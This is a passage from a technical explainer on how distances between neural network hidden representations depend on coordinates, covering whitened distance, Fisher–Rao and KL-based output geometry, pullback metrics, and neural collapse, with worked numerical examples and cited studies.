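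The second objective penalises the two sets of vectors separately, so this rescaling changes the penalty. Its solution is unique apart from rotations, so the cosines are unique too. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best cosines for judging which items are alike in meaning. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. The pattern of item cosines differed greatly across three rescalings of the first objective's solution and the unique solution of the second. They compared the patterns by eye.

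The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties, but they don't test this.

### Whether training selects the coordinates

People look up nearest neighbours in the coordinates that training produced, without first multiplying the hidden layer by an arbitrary matrix. One could reasonably object that those coordinates are special.

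Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of all squared weights, supports this objection. Suppose the squared weights leading into one hidden coordinate sum to $a$, and those leading out of it sum to $b$. Multiplying the coordinate by $s$, with compensation in the next layer, changes its share of the penalty to

$$s^2 a + \frac{b}{s^2},$$

which is smallest when $s^4 = b/a$. At that scale the incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. Two rescaled networks with identical outputs therefore have different penalties, and training with weight decay pushes towards the one with the lower penalty.

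In the five-case example, the first coordinate has no outgoing weight, so $b = 0$ and the penalty keeps falling as $s$ shrinks. With enough training, weight decay would shrink the coordinate towards zero, and the new case's nearest neighbour would be an A case, in agreement with the label. But if a third class used the first coordinate, the penalty would no longer drive it to zero, and the new case could remain nearest to a B case.

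*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) examines which requirements fix the distances between hidden representations in linear networks with one hidden layer. If a network only has to fit the training data optimally, its hidden representations can take nearly any form. In one example, the points trace an elephant. If the network must also have the smallest possible sum of squared weights, the training data determine the dot products between all the hidden representations, and therefore all distances between cases. The representations can then differ only by rotations and reflections. Requiring the network to tolerate small random changes to its weights also fixes the distances, though generally to different values. Requiring good performance on new data or tolerance of noise in the inputs does not fix them.

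Braun and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted labels for the entire training set stayed the same. Keeping the labels the same is a weaker condition than keeping the outputs identical, because the logits can change as long as the highest one stays highest. The result still shows that the labels alone do little to constrain the distances between hidden activations.

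The nonlinear steps between layers also support the objection. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces each negative number in a list with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Absorbing $D$ into the weights on both sides of a ReLU requires moving $D$ past it, which is impossible for most matrices. For example, ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. A matrix that first adds the second coordinate to the first gives $(0, -1)$, which ReLU turns into $(0, 0)$, and no later layer can recover the lost 1. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) lists which matrices are compatible with each nonlinearity. The matrices compatible with ReLU reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a positive number. Those compatible with a bell-shaped nonlinearity can only reorder coordinates and flip signs, which changes no distance.

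ReLU allows the rescaling in the five-case example because the factor of 0.1 on one coordinate is positive. ReLU outputs can't be negative, but adding 1 to both coordinates of every case removes the negative values, and changing the offset keeps the labels the same. The matrix used on the miniature network mixes coordinates, so using it generally requires adding a linear step to the network after the ReLU, as Cain does.

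Normalisation layers restrict the coordinates further. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each coordinate to a standard mean and spread across a batch of cases, then applies a learned scale and offset. Multiplying a coordinate by 0.1 just before this step therefore has almost no effect on the step's output. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes batch normalisation as an invertible linear map that changes a network's behaviour, and gives this as a reason to doubt that a similarity measure should ignore all such maps. The reparameterisation argument avoids this difficulty because it pairs every change of coordinates with a compensating change to the next layer.

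The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes, also affects the result. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) compares plain gradient descent with Adam, a popular alternative that adapts the step size for each parameter separately. When a model's starting weights are rotated in a way that leaves its error unchanged, gradient descent reaches the same solution, rotated, but Adam reaches a different one. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that certain random rotations of the parameters make Adam perform worse, and *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports strong evidence that only some choices of axes lead to good representations. These findings bear on distance only indirectly. Rotating a finished representation changes no distance, but changing the optimiser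 can lead to a solution that differs by more than a rotation.

The best evidence that trained distances carry information comes from comparing separate networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) used CKA, a score that measures whether pairs of cases with large dot products in one network also have large ones in another. Rotations and uniform scaling don't affect CKA, but other choices of $D$ do. CKA showed consistent relationships between the layers of networks trained from different random starting points, while CCA, an older score that no invertible $D$ affects, did not. If the distances produced by training were random, CKA could not have shown this pattern.

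The objection therefore shows that distances in a trained network are not meaningless, but it does not justify inferring a case's label from its nearest neighbour. Weight decay, the optimiser and the nonlinearity all help determine which case is nearest, and two networks can give identical outputs on every possible input even though the same case has different nearest neighbours in each. The nearest neighbour reflects how a particular network computes its outputs, and one has to measure whether it tends to have the same label as the case.

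### Whitened distance

Another response is to use a distance that $D$ cannot change. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the training representations, which records how much they vary in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. Whitened distance, also called Mahalanobis distance, is

$$d_\Sigma(u, v) = \sqrt{(u-v)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (u-v)}.$$

A difference counts for less in a direction where the data vary a lot, and for more where they vary little. If $D$ changes the representations, it changes their covariance to $D\Sigma D^{\top}$. The new squared distance is then

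$$(u-v)^{\top} D^{\top} (D\Sigma D^{\top})^{-1} D (u-v) = (u-v)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (u-v),$$

because $(D\Sigma D^{\top})^{-1} = (D^{\top})^{-1}\Sigma^{-1}D^{-1}$ and the factors of $D$ cancel. One can get the same distances by multiplying every representation by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ and then using ordinary Euclidean distance. Other whitening matrices exist, but they differ from this one only by a rotation, which preserves dot products, as *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) points out.

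The five training cases in the running example give

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5.36 & -1.56 \\ -1.56 & 0.56 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The table compares the resulting distances from the new case with the two earlier sets.

| Training case | Label | Original distance | First coordinate × 0.1 | Whitened distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | A | 4.04 | 0.72 | 2.45 |
| (1, 1.2) | A | 3.10 | 0.85 | **1.32** |
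| (−1, 0.8) | A | 5.02 | **0.64** | 3.90 |
| (4, −0.4) | B | **0.80** | 0.80 | 2.46 |
| (5, −0.6) | B | 1.41 | 1.00 | 2.22 |

Each of the three distances gives a different nearest case (in bold), but the prediction is A every time. After whitening, the nearest case is $(1, 1.2)$ because the second coordinate tends to rise as the first falls in these data, and the step from the new case to $(1, 1.2)$ follows that trend. Whitening gives less weight to such a step than to one that goes against the trend, like the step to $(4, -0.4)$. Computing the last column from the rescaled coordinates would give the same values.

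Whitened distance agrees with the label here, but this isn't guaranteed, because its formula uses the spread of the data and not the labels or $W$. The distance also depends on which cases are used to compute $\Sigma$, so adding training cases can change the distance between two old ones.

Whitening may also amplify noise. In Cain's Digits network, the variance of the hidden representations was about 36.6 in the most variable direction and about 0.015 in the least variable. Whitening divides differences in the first direction by $\sqrt{36.6}$, about 6, and multiplies those in the second by $1/\sqrt{0.015}$, about 8. A difference in the least variable direction therefore counts roughly 49 times as much as before, relative to one in the most variable direction. This ratio is the condition number, and it is well above the 20 at which more than a third of the nearest neighbours changed on CIFAR-10.

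After whitening, every direction contributes equally to the average squared distance between two cases. If 900 of 1,000 directions contain only small random variation, those 900 supply 90% of that average. *Feature Structure Distillation with Centered Kernel Alignment in BERT Transferring* (2022) describes a related weakness in CCA, which is sensitive to small disturbances when the spread of the representations is very uneven. One remedy is to give more weight to the most variable directions. Another is to add a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $\Sigma$, which also helps when some direction has no variance and $\Sigma^{-1}$ doesn't exist. But adding the constant makes the result depend on the coordinates again, because $D\Sigma D^{\top} + \lambda I$ generally differs from $D(\Sigma + \lambda I)D^{\top}$.

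Low-variance directions can carry information as well as noise. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) suggests that whitening helps with sentence vectors because it amplifies low-variance directions in which concepts lie. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) cites earlier work for the claim that whitening generally improves such vectors. Both points concern similarity of meaning between texts, so they give little reason to expect whitening to improve agreement with a classifier's labels.

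Requiring a distance to stay the same under every $D$ narrows the choice, but whitened distance is not the only one that qualifies. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the causal inner product, which whitens a language model's read-out vectors by their own covariance across the vocabulary. The corresponding distance between two representations gives more weight to directions along which the read-out vectors vary more. It also stays the same under every $D$, but it can rank neighbours differently from the distance whitened by the data.

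### Goodman on similarity

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argues that everyday claims of similarity are also incomplete unless they specify the respects in which two things are similar. He compares them to claims about motion, which are incomplete without a frame of reference.

Goodman first rules out measuring similarity by counting shared properties. If a property is just a class of things, then in a world of $n$ things any two of them belong together to exactly $2^{n-2}$ classes, so every pair shares the same number of properties. One must therefore select the properties that matter and weight them, and the weights depend on who is comparing and why. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a spectator may compare bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination and owner. Each can pick a different pair of bags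 as the most alike.

In a representation space, $D$ does this weighting. When $D$ is diagonal, the squared distance is $\sum_i D_{ii}^2 (u_i - v_i)^2$, and each factor $D_{ii}^2$ is the weight on one respect. The coordinates need not correspond to respects a person would recognise. To find coordinates that do, Yamagiwa and colleagues rotated whitened word vectors until their coordinates were as statistically independent as possible. The words "ultraviolet" and "light" had a cosine similarity of 0.485, of which 0.296 came from a single coordinate whose top words concerned the spectrum. A different rotation gave the same total but spread it over many coordinates with no clear meaning, so the same overall similarity can break down into very different respects.

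A trained network, a layer and a distance formula together supply the frame of reference that Goodman asks for. Anyone can check which training case is "nearest in Euclidean distance at the penultimate layer of this network", but "the training case that the network finds most similar" is an incomplete description because it doesn't state how to weight the differences between cases.

Goodman also objects that similarity is redundant even when the respect is named. If two things are said to be alike in being red, "alike" adds nothing to the statement that both are red. Explaining a label by similarity along the read-out direction has the same problem. With two classes, inputs are similar in that respect when they have nearly the same difference between the two logits, so the explanation restates the scores it was supposed to explain.

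## Distance measured by the change in the output

A distance can also take its weights from the network's outputs. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, want a geometry in which two representations are close if they produce similar outputs, since producing outputs is what the network uses them for. Two cases are then similar when their output probabilities are similar, however far apart they lie in the representation space. (Gradient similarity, which compares the parameter changes that training on each case would cause, also looks beyond the representation.)

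### KL divergence

The usual measure of how much one list of probabilities $q$ differs from another list $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

The divergence between two lists of probabilities is the sum, over all classes, of the first probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the second. Identical lists have a divergence of zero. With two classes, if one case gets a probability of 0.55 for class A and another gets 0.45, the divergence is about 0.02. If the second case gets 0.99 instead, the divergence is about 1.39.

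KL divergence isn't symmetric. It is 0.54 from 0.99 to 0.55 but 1.39 from 0.55 to 0.99, and the order can determine which case is nearest. In the miniature network from the first section, the new case at $(4, 3)$ has a probability of 0.73 for A. The B case at $(3, 4)$ has 0.27, and both A cases, at $(7, 1)$ and $(9, 3)$, have about 0.998. With the new case as $p$, the divergence is 0.46 for the B case and 1.03 for the A cases, so the B case is nearest. With the stored case as $p$, the divergence is still 0.46 for the B case but 0.30 for the A cases, so the A cases are nearest.

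### The effect of a small change

For two representations that are very close together, the order stops mattering and the divergence has a simple form. Write $S(h) = \ln \sum_c e^{z_c}$ for the logarithm of the sum in the softmax's denominator. Then $\ln p_c = z_c - S(h)$, and substituting this into the definition gives a formula that Park and colleagues take as their starting point:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h \,\|\, p_{h'}) = S(h') - S(h) - \nabla S(h) \cdot (h' - h).$$

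The last two terms are the value of $S(h')$ that one would predict by extending $S$ in a straight line from $h$. The divergence is the error of that prediction, so it comes entirely from the curvature of $S$. For a small step $\delta$ it is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h \,\|\, p_{h+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} G\, \delta,$$

where $G$, the Fisher matrix, contains the second derivatives of $S$ at $h$. It does the same job as the matrix $G$ in the previous section, setting how much a difference in each direction counts, but now it varies from one representation to the next.

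Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, gives a short proof of its explicit form. The derivative of $\ln p_c$ with respect to $h$ is $w_c - \bar w$, where $\bar w = \sum_c p_c w_c$ is the average read-out vector under the output probabilities. This leads to

$$G = \sum_c p_c\, (w_c - \bar w)(w_c - \bar w)^{\top} = W^{\top}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^{\top}\right) W,$$

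which is the covariance of the read-out weights when each class counts in proportion to its probability.

A step $\delta$ changes the logit of class $c$ by $w_c \cdot \delta$, and $\delta^{\top} G\, \delta$ is the variance of these changes under the output probabilities. If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and the variance is zero. A class with almost no probability adds almost nothing to the variance.

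The causal inner product from the previous section also uses a covariance of the read-out vectors, but it weights every token equally. Park and colleagues object that the same change in the difference between two logits can correspond to very different changes in probability, depending on the other logits. Weighting tokens by their probability accounts for this.

With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of A and $v = w_A - w_B$ the read-out direction. The matrix reduces to

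$$G = p(1-p)\, v v^{\top}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta^{\top} G\, \delta = p(1-p)\,(v \cdot \delta)^2.$$

Any step at right angles to the read-out direction $v$ has length zero, so this measure counts only the part of a difference that lies along $v$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, so the same step produces about 25 times as much divergence at the decision boundary as at $p = 0.99$. For example, a step that raises $z_A - z_B$ by 0.1 moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.525, but from 0.99 only to 0.9909.

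Kuntz, Plehn and colleagues mapped this effect in *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (2026), using a network that compresses each image of a handwritten digit to two numbers and classifies the image from them. The overall size of $G$ was largest along the decision boundaries and small inside the classes.

### Earlier layers and larger distances

At an earlier layer, the remaining layers turn $\delta$ into approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the product of their Jacobians. Substituting $J\delta$ for $\delta$ gives the matrix for that layer:

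$$G_{\text{earlier}} = J^{\top} G\, J.$$

This is called the pullback metric because it carries a measure of length on the outputs back to the representations that produce them. *Pulling back information geometry* (2021) applies the same construction to generative models. In the earlier example with five doubling layers, the pullback metric gives squared differences in the second coordinate $32^2$, or 1,024, times as much weight, so the output-based distance between two cases is the same before the doublings as after them.

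The quadratic formula holds only for small steps. To compare cases that are far apart, one can divide a path between their output distributions into tiny steps, give each step the length $\sqrt{\delta^{\top} G\, \delta}$, and add the lengths up. *The Fisher-Rao Loss for Learning under Label Noise* (2022) defines the Fisher–Rao distance between two distributions in this way, as the length of the shortest such path. For the outputs of a softmax there is an exact formula, which *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (2021) proves:

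$$d(p, q) = 2 \arccos \sum_c \sqrt{p_c\, q_c}.$$

*Igeood* (2022) derives the Fisher–Rao distance by replacing each probability $p_c$ with $2\sqrt{p_c}$. The squares of these numbers add up to 4, so every distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 2. Fisher lengths are ordinary lengths on that sphere, and the shortest path between two points is an arc whose length is the radius times the angle between them. The distance is symmetric and ranges from zero for identical outputs to $\pi$ for outputs where no class has nonzero probability in both.

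The shortest path that stays within the representation space can be longer than this arc. A language model whose representations have a few thousand coordinates can't produce every distribution over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, so the arc may include distributions that the model can't produce.

### The same distance in any coordinates

Replacing $h$ by $Dh$ and $W$ by $WD^{-1}$ leaves every output probability unchanged, as the previous section showed, so KL divergence and Fisher–Rao distance do not change either. The vector $\delta$ becomes $D\delta$ and the matrix $G$ becomes $(D^{-1})^{\top} G D^{-1}$, so $\delta^{\top} G \delta$ stays the same.

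In the five-case example, the new case $x = (4, 0.4)$ has a probability of 0.60 for A. Whatever $D$ is, the distances to the training cases are as follows.

| Training case | Label | Probability of A | Euclidean distance from $x$ | Fisher–Rao distance from $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | A | 0.73 | 4.04 | 0.28 |
| (1, 1.2) | A | 0.77 | 3.10 | 0.37 |
| (−1, 0.8) | A | 0.69 | 5.02 | **0.19** |
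| (4, −0.4) | B | 0.40 | **0.80** | 0.40 |
| (5, −0.6) | B | 0.35 | 1.41 | 0.49 |

All three A cases are now closer than either B case. The nearest is $(-1, 0.8)$, which was also the nearest along the read-out direction alone.

Whitened distance also stays the same under every $D$, so this property alone is no reason to prefer Fisher–Rao distance. A theorem by the statistician Chentsov does provide a reason. Suppose we split the class "dog" into "dog, heads" and "dog, tails", and toss a fair coin for each image to decide between them. The new outputs contain no more information about the image, so the distance between two images should not change. The sum of squared differences between their probabilities fails this test, because the split halves the contribution from "dog". Chentsov proved that, apart from a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only way of assigning lengths to small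 changes in probabilities that passes every test of this kind. The theorem is about probability distributions in general, and doesn't show that people would judge two images with similar outputs to be alike.

### Measurements in language models

Picozzi (2026) tested the quadratic formula on 11 language models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, a single-author preprint from September 2026. Picozzi made small changes to the activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model, predicted the KL divergence from $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} G\, \delta$, and then measured the actual divergence. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

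Calculus guarantees this agreement for any smooth network if the steps are small enough. The result therefore mainly confirms that one can compute the pullback metric accurately through many layers and that steps of this size are small enough.

The formula also did well on a test with larger changes. Picozzi used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that splits an activation into a sum of recurring components, and set one active component to zero at a time. Across 303 such removals in a model with 410 million parameters, the predicted divergences had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual ones. The strength of the component's activation alone, without any information about the output, already gave a correlation of 0.896.

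A third experiment gives an idea of how poorly Euclidean length can measure effects on the output. Picozzi changed activations to produce the same chosen change in the output with either the smallest Euclidean step or a step chosen with $G$. The Euclidean step disturbed the rest of the output about 12 times as much as the other step a quarter of the way through the models, and about 7 times as much three quarters of the way through. The measured advantage of using $G$ averaged 92% of the predicted advantage with the smallest changes, but 76% with changes ten times as large.

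Picozzi also tested whether different models agree about which texts are similar. Ten models of several architectures, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, each processed the same 200 sentence openings from Wikipedia. For each model, Picozzi computed the Fisher–Rao distance between the next-token distributions for every pair of openings, then compared how two models ranked the pairs from nearest to farthest. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.88 for output distances, but only 0.62 for cosine distances between activations in a middle layer and 0.61 in the last layer.

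This gap is weaker evidence for output-based distance than it looks. The models all learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, and any two models that did so perfectly would have the same output distances regardless of their hidden layers. Picozzi similarly attributes the agreement to how well the models predict. The activations' score also depends on each model's arbitrary coordinates, and it fell further when Picozzi randomly stretched them. A high score shows that a measure gives consistent results across models, not that it captures similarity of meaning. When Picozzi averaged the models' rankings and compared them with those of a separate network that scores texts for similarity of meaning, the correlation reached 0.44 on prompts whose next token answers a factual question.

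### What lies between two representations

In output-based geometry, "halfway" between two cases can also mean two different things. Park and colleagues distinguish a straight line that averages the representations from one that averages the mean read-out vectors $\bar w$, which amounts to mixing the two output distributions.

Averaging two representations averages their logits, so the probability of each class at the midpoint is proportional to $\sqrt{p_c\, q_c}$. This shifts probability from classes that are likely at only one end to classes that are likely at both. Park and colleagues demonstrate this with MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches texts to images. Halfway between the representations of "a black dog" and "a white dog", the probability of a picture of a black-and-white dog was substantially higher than at either end.

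Suppose the three pictures have probabilities of 0.79 (black dog), 0.01 (white dog) and 0.20 (black-and-white dog) at one end, and 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20 at the other. At the midpoint of the representations, the probabilities are 0.24, 0.24 and 0.53, so the predicted label is "black-and-white dog", which is not the prediction at either end. Averaging the two distributions instead gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

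Park and colleagues use the second kind of line to change one property of an output while disturbing the others as little as possible. In Gemma-3-4B, a language model, they tried to turn verbs such as "maintain" into "maintains". Adding a fixed vector to the representation shifted some probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, while their method mostly moved it from one verb form to the other. They prove that the method best preserves the other properties, but only by assuming that the output separates cleanly into the target property and everything else, which is often untrue in practice. They tested only representations that feed directly into the softmax.

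### Why the nearest case can still have another label

Take three cases with probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.99 for class A. The first and third have the label A, and the second has the label B. Their Fisher–Rao distances are

$$d(0.55,\, 0.45) \approx 0.20, \qquad d(0.55,\, 0.99) \approx 1.27.$$

The first case is therefore about six times as far from the case with the same label as from the case with a different label. If distance were measured by the difference between the logits, it would be eleven times as far. Giving extra length to steps near the boundary reduces the imbalance but does not remove it.

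No other distance would help, as long as it changes gradually with the probabilities. If three cases have probabilities $0.5 + \varepsilon$, $0.5 - \varepsilon$ and 0.99, the distance between the first two approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The distance from the first to the third approaches the distance between 0.5 and 0.99, which is positive for any measure that distinguishes them. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the second case is therefore the nearest to the first, although their labels differ. With Fisher–Rao distance, this holds whenever the first case's probability is between 0.5 and about 0.72.

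This argument fails only for a distance that jumps at the boundary. For example, one could add 10 to the distance between any two cases with different labels. The nearest stored case would then always share the label if any stored case did, but only because the distance already included the label.

The original cases in the miniature network show the mismatch. The new case at $(4, 3)$ is 0.96 from the B case at $(3, 4)$ and 0.99 from both A cases, so a B case is still the nearest. Doubling the read-out weights doubles all the logits and leaves every label the same, but the new case is now 1.73 from that B case and 0.70 from the A cases. Fisher–Rao distance stays the same under changes that preserve the probabilities, but not under changes that preserve only the labels. People often rescale a trained network's logits in this way, dividing them by a constant to correct overconfident probabilities.

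With two classes, cases with the same label can be at most $\pi/2$ (about 1.57) apart in Fisher–Rao distance, whereas Euclidean distance has no such limit. With more classes, the limit is larger. Suppose one photograph gets 0.51 for "fox" and 0.49 for "dog", and another gets 0.51 for "fox" and 0.49 for "cat". Both are labelled "fox", but they are 2.07 apart. A third photograph, with 0.49 for "fox" and 0.51 for "dog", is labelled "dog" but is only 0.04 from the first.

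### What the measure hides

Output-based distance misses differences that do not affect the output, and these may be the ones a person studying the network wants to find. Suppose a classifier of skin lesions gives one photograph a probability of 0.97 for "malignant" because the lesion has a ragged edge, and gives another the same probability because a ruler is next to the lesion. The output-based distance between the photographs is zero, but a distance measured at a hidden layer could separate them and help someone notice that the classifier relies on rulers.

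*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022) pulls an output metric back to the inputs and calls the result a "pseudodistance", because it is zero between any two inputs with the same output. Part II (2021) shows that a classifier has one fewer independent direction of non-zero length than it has classes. A classifier of ten digits therefore has nine such directions at each input, and a 784-pixel image can change in the other 775 without any immediate effect on the output. Part II also gives a method for following the zero-length directions from one image to others that produce the same output.

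If a network has more classes than coordinates, its outputs may retain everything in $h$, and then only identical representations are at distance zero. Picozzi cites work that reconstructed much of a language model's prompt from its next-token probabilities alone. But different representations can still be very close together, especially when the network is confident. Park and colleagues describe a representation that gives almost all its probability to male words such as "father" and "uncle". Because the likely words are all male, $G$ is nearly zero in the direction that would change "father" to "mother". A small difference in gender between two such representations would barely affect the distance.

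Kuntz and colleagues observed this loss of detail in a simplified task with two digits, 1 and 7, that differed in the length of the top line and the tilt of the vertical line. They traced three paths through the representation space, one of which stayed inside a single class. Its Fisher–Rao length was much smaller than its Euclidean length, even though the length of the top line changed rapidly at the start. The representation reflected the change in shape, but the classifier's confidence was so high that the change had little effect on its output.

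A similar problem arises when comparing two networks. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes two models that assign increasingly high probability to the same classes, so that the KL divergence between their outputs approaches zero. Picozzi cites the paper to show the limits of what a small KL divergence can guarantee about representations.

The next token is also a narrow definition of a language model's output. Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, points to methods that speed up text generation by drafting several tokens from a model's last hidden state. Their success suggests that this state contains much more information than the next token requires. For example, two contexts can both require "the" as the next word and then continue in completely different ways. A distance based on the next token would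 be close to zero for these contexts, and telling them apart would require comparing the probabilities of longer continuations.

One compromise is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix and use $G + \alpha I$. Picozzi does this when computing changes to activations, as do Park and colleagues, because $G$ often has no usable inverse. Every difference would then add a little to the distance, including the one between the ragged edge and the ruler. But the added term depends on the coordinates, as it does for whitened distance. Picozzi changed a model's coordinates without changing its outputs, then added a new identity matrix in the new coordinates. The error in the computed direction was typically larger than the direction's original length.

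## What training on labels does to distances between cases

The cases had fixed positions in the earlier examples, but training moves each one in a direction that depends on its annotated label. If training gathered each class tightly enough around its own mean, each case's nearest neighbor would always share its label.

### How a training step moves a representation

For a training case with annotated label $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p_y$, which is small when the network gives that label a high probability. Gradient descent changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If it could move the representation itself, the direction would be

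$$w_y - \bar w = \sum_{c \neq y} p_c\,(w_y - w_c),$$

where $\bar w$ is again the average read-out vector under the output probabilities. The case moves towards the weights of its own class and away from those of each other class, in proportion to the probability that the other class still has.

Suppose the case at $(4, 3)$ in the miniature network is a training case of class A. Class B has a probability of 0.27 there, so a step of size 1 moves the case by $0.27 \times (1, -1)$, to $(4.27, 2.73)$. The B case at $(3, 4)$ moves the opposite way, to $(2.73, 4.27)$, and the distance between the two cases grows from 1.41 to 2.17. The A case at $(9, 3)$ moves by only about 0.002 in each coordinate, because its label is already almost certain.

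With two classes, every such step lies along the read-out direction. Cases with small margins move the most, so cases of one class become more alike along that direction. The loss doesn't change differences perpendicular to it. In the five-case example, the A cases at $(-1, 0.8)$ and $(1, 1.2)$ would stay two units apart in the first coordinate. However, weight decay, as described earlier, can shrink a coordinate that the read-out ignores.

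Each step also moves $w_y$ towards $h$ and the other classes' weights away from it, so each class's weights come to resemble the representations of its cases.

Much of the theory treats each $h$ as freely adjustable, although in a real network a change to a layer's parameters moves the representations of all cases at once. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) reviews this work. One result is that replacing the logits of all cases in a class by their average never raises the average loss. Another is that once the network classifies every training case correctly, scaling up all the logits brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite arrangement is best. If the logits have a maximum length, the best arrangement puts each class at a single point, with all the points equally far apart.

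### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the penultimate layers of trained networks and called it neural collapse. It develops mostly after the training error has reached zero, while the loss is still falling. To describe it they use the overall mean $\mu_G$ of the training representations and two covariance matrices. $\Sigma_W$ records how cases vary around their own class mean, and $\Sigma_B$ records how the class means vary around $\mu_G$. With $C$ classes of equal size, the four properties are:

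1. Cases gather at their class mean, so $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
2. The class means become equally far from $\mu_G$ and equally far from each other. The cosine between any two of the vectors $\mu_c - \mu_G$ approaches $-1/(C-1)$, which is an angle of 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. This shape is a simplex.
3. Each weight vector $w_c$ lines up with $\mu_c - \mu_G$, apart from a common scale.
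4. The read-out assigns each case the label of the nearest class mean.

For the first property, Papyan and colleagues measure the within-class spread relative to the separation between the means:

$$\text{spread} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right).$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal, and the pseudoinverse $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ inverts $\Sigma_B$ only in the directions where the class means differ. The miniature network's original four training cases have a spread of about 0.12. Moving each case halfway to its class mean would reduce the spread to 0.03.

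For the fourth property they measure how often the network and the nearest-mean rule disagree over $N$ cases:

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\Big\{ i : \arg\max_c\,(w_c \cdot h_i + b_c) \;\neq\; \arg\min_c \lVert h_i - \mu_c \rVert \Big\}.$$

Variation at right angles to all the differences between class means affects neither number, because it adds nothing to the measured spread and never changes which class mean is nearest to a case. It can change which other case is nearest, so both numbers could be zero in a network where many cases have a nearest neighbour from another class.

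### Why exact collapse would remove the mismatch

Papyan and colleagues prove that the first two properties imply the other two if the read-out is optimal for the collapsed representations. Their proof covers the read-out that minimizes squared error and the one that cross-entropy approaches when the representations are fixed. The logit of class $c$ is then a constant plus a positive multiple of $(\mu_c - \mu_G)\cdot(h - \mu_G)$. By the algebra in the first section, with positions measured from $\mu_G$, the nearest class mean is the one with the largest value of $(\mu_c - \mu_G)\cdot(h - \mu_G) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_c - \mu_G \rVert^2$. The last term is the same for every class because the means are equally far from $\mu_G$, so the class with the highest logit also has the nearest mean. This is true of any $h$, including that of a new case. If every training case sits exactly on its class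 mean, the nearest training case also has the predicted label.

Which class mean is nearest to a training case doesn't depend on the coordinates. An invertible matrix $D$ can't separate identical points or merge different ones, so each training case remains at distance zero from its own class mean and at a positive distance from every other. But stretching the space can change which mean is nearest to a new case.

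Real clusters keep some width. Suppose every training case lies within $\varepsilon$ of its class mean, and a new case is $d_1$ from the nearest mean and $d_2$ from the second nearest. Every stored case of the nearest class is then at most $d_1 + \varepsilon$ away, and every case of another class is at least $d_2 - \varepsilon$ away. The nearest case is certain to have the predicted label only if

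$$d_2 - d_1 > 2\varepsilon.$$

If the miniature network's means for A and B are at $(8, 2)$ and $(2, 8)$, the decision boundary is exactly halfway between them. The new case at $(4, 3)$ is 4.12 from A's mean and 5.39 from B's, so the guarantee applies as long as $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.63. For a new case on the boundary, $d_1 = d_2$, so the guarantee doesn't apply for any positive $\varepsilon$. Narrower clusters therefore shrink the zone where a mismatch can occur, but only exact collapse removes it.

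### Disagreement early and late in training

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of image classifiers (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. They trained for 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and 350 on the others, with weight decay and equal numbers of images per class. They tried many learning rates, training 480 networks, and kept the one with the best final test error for each pairing of dataset and architecture. They then compared the label the network gave each test image with the class whose training mean was nearest. The disagreement tended towards zero as training continued, but they published only curves, without exact values.

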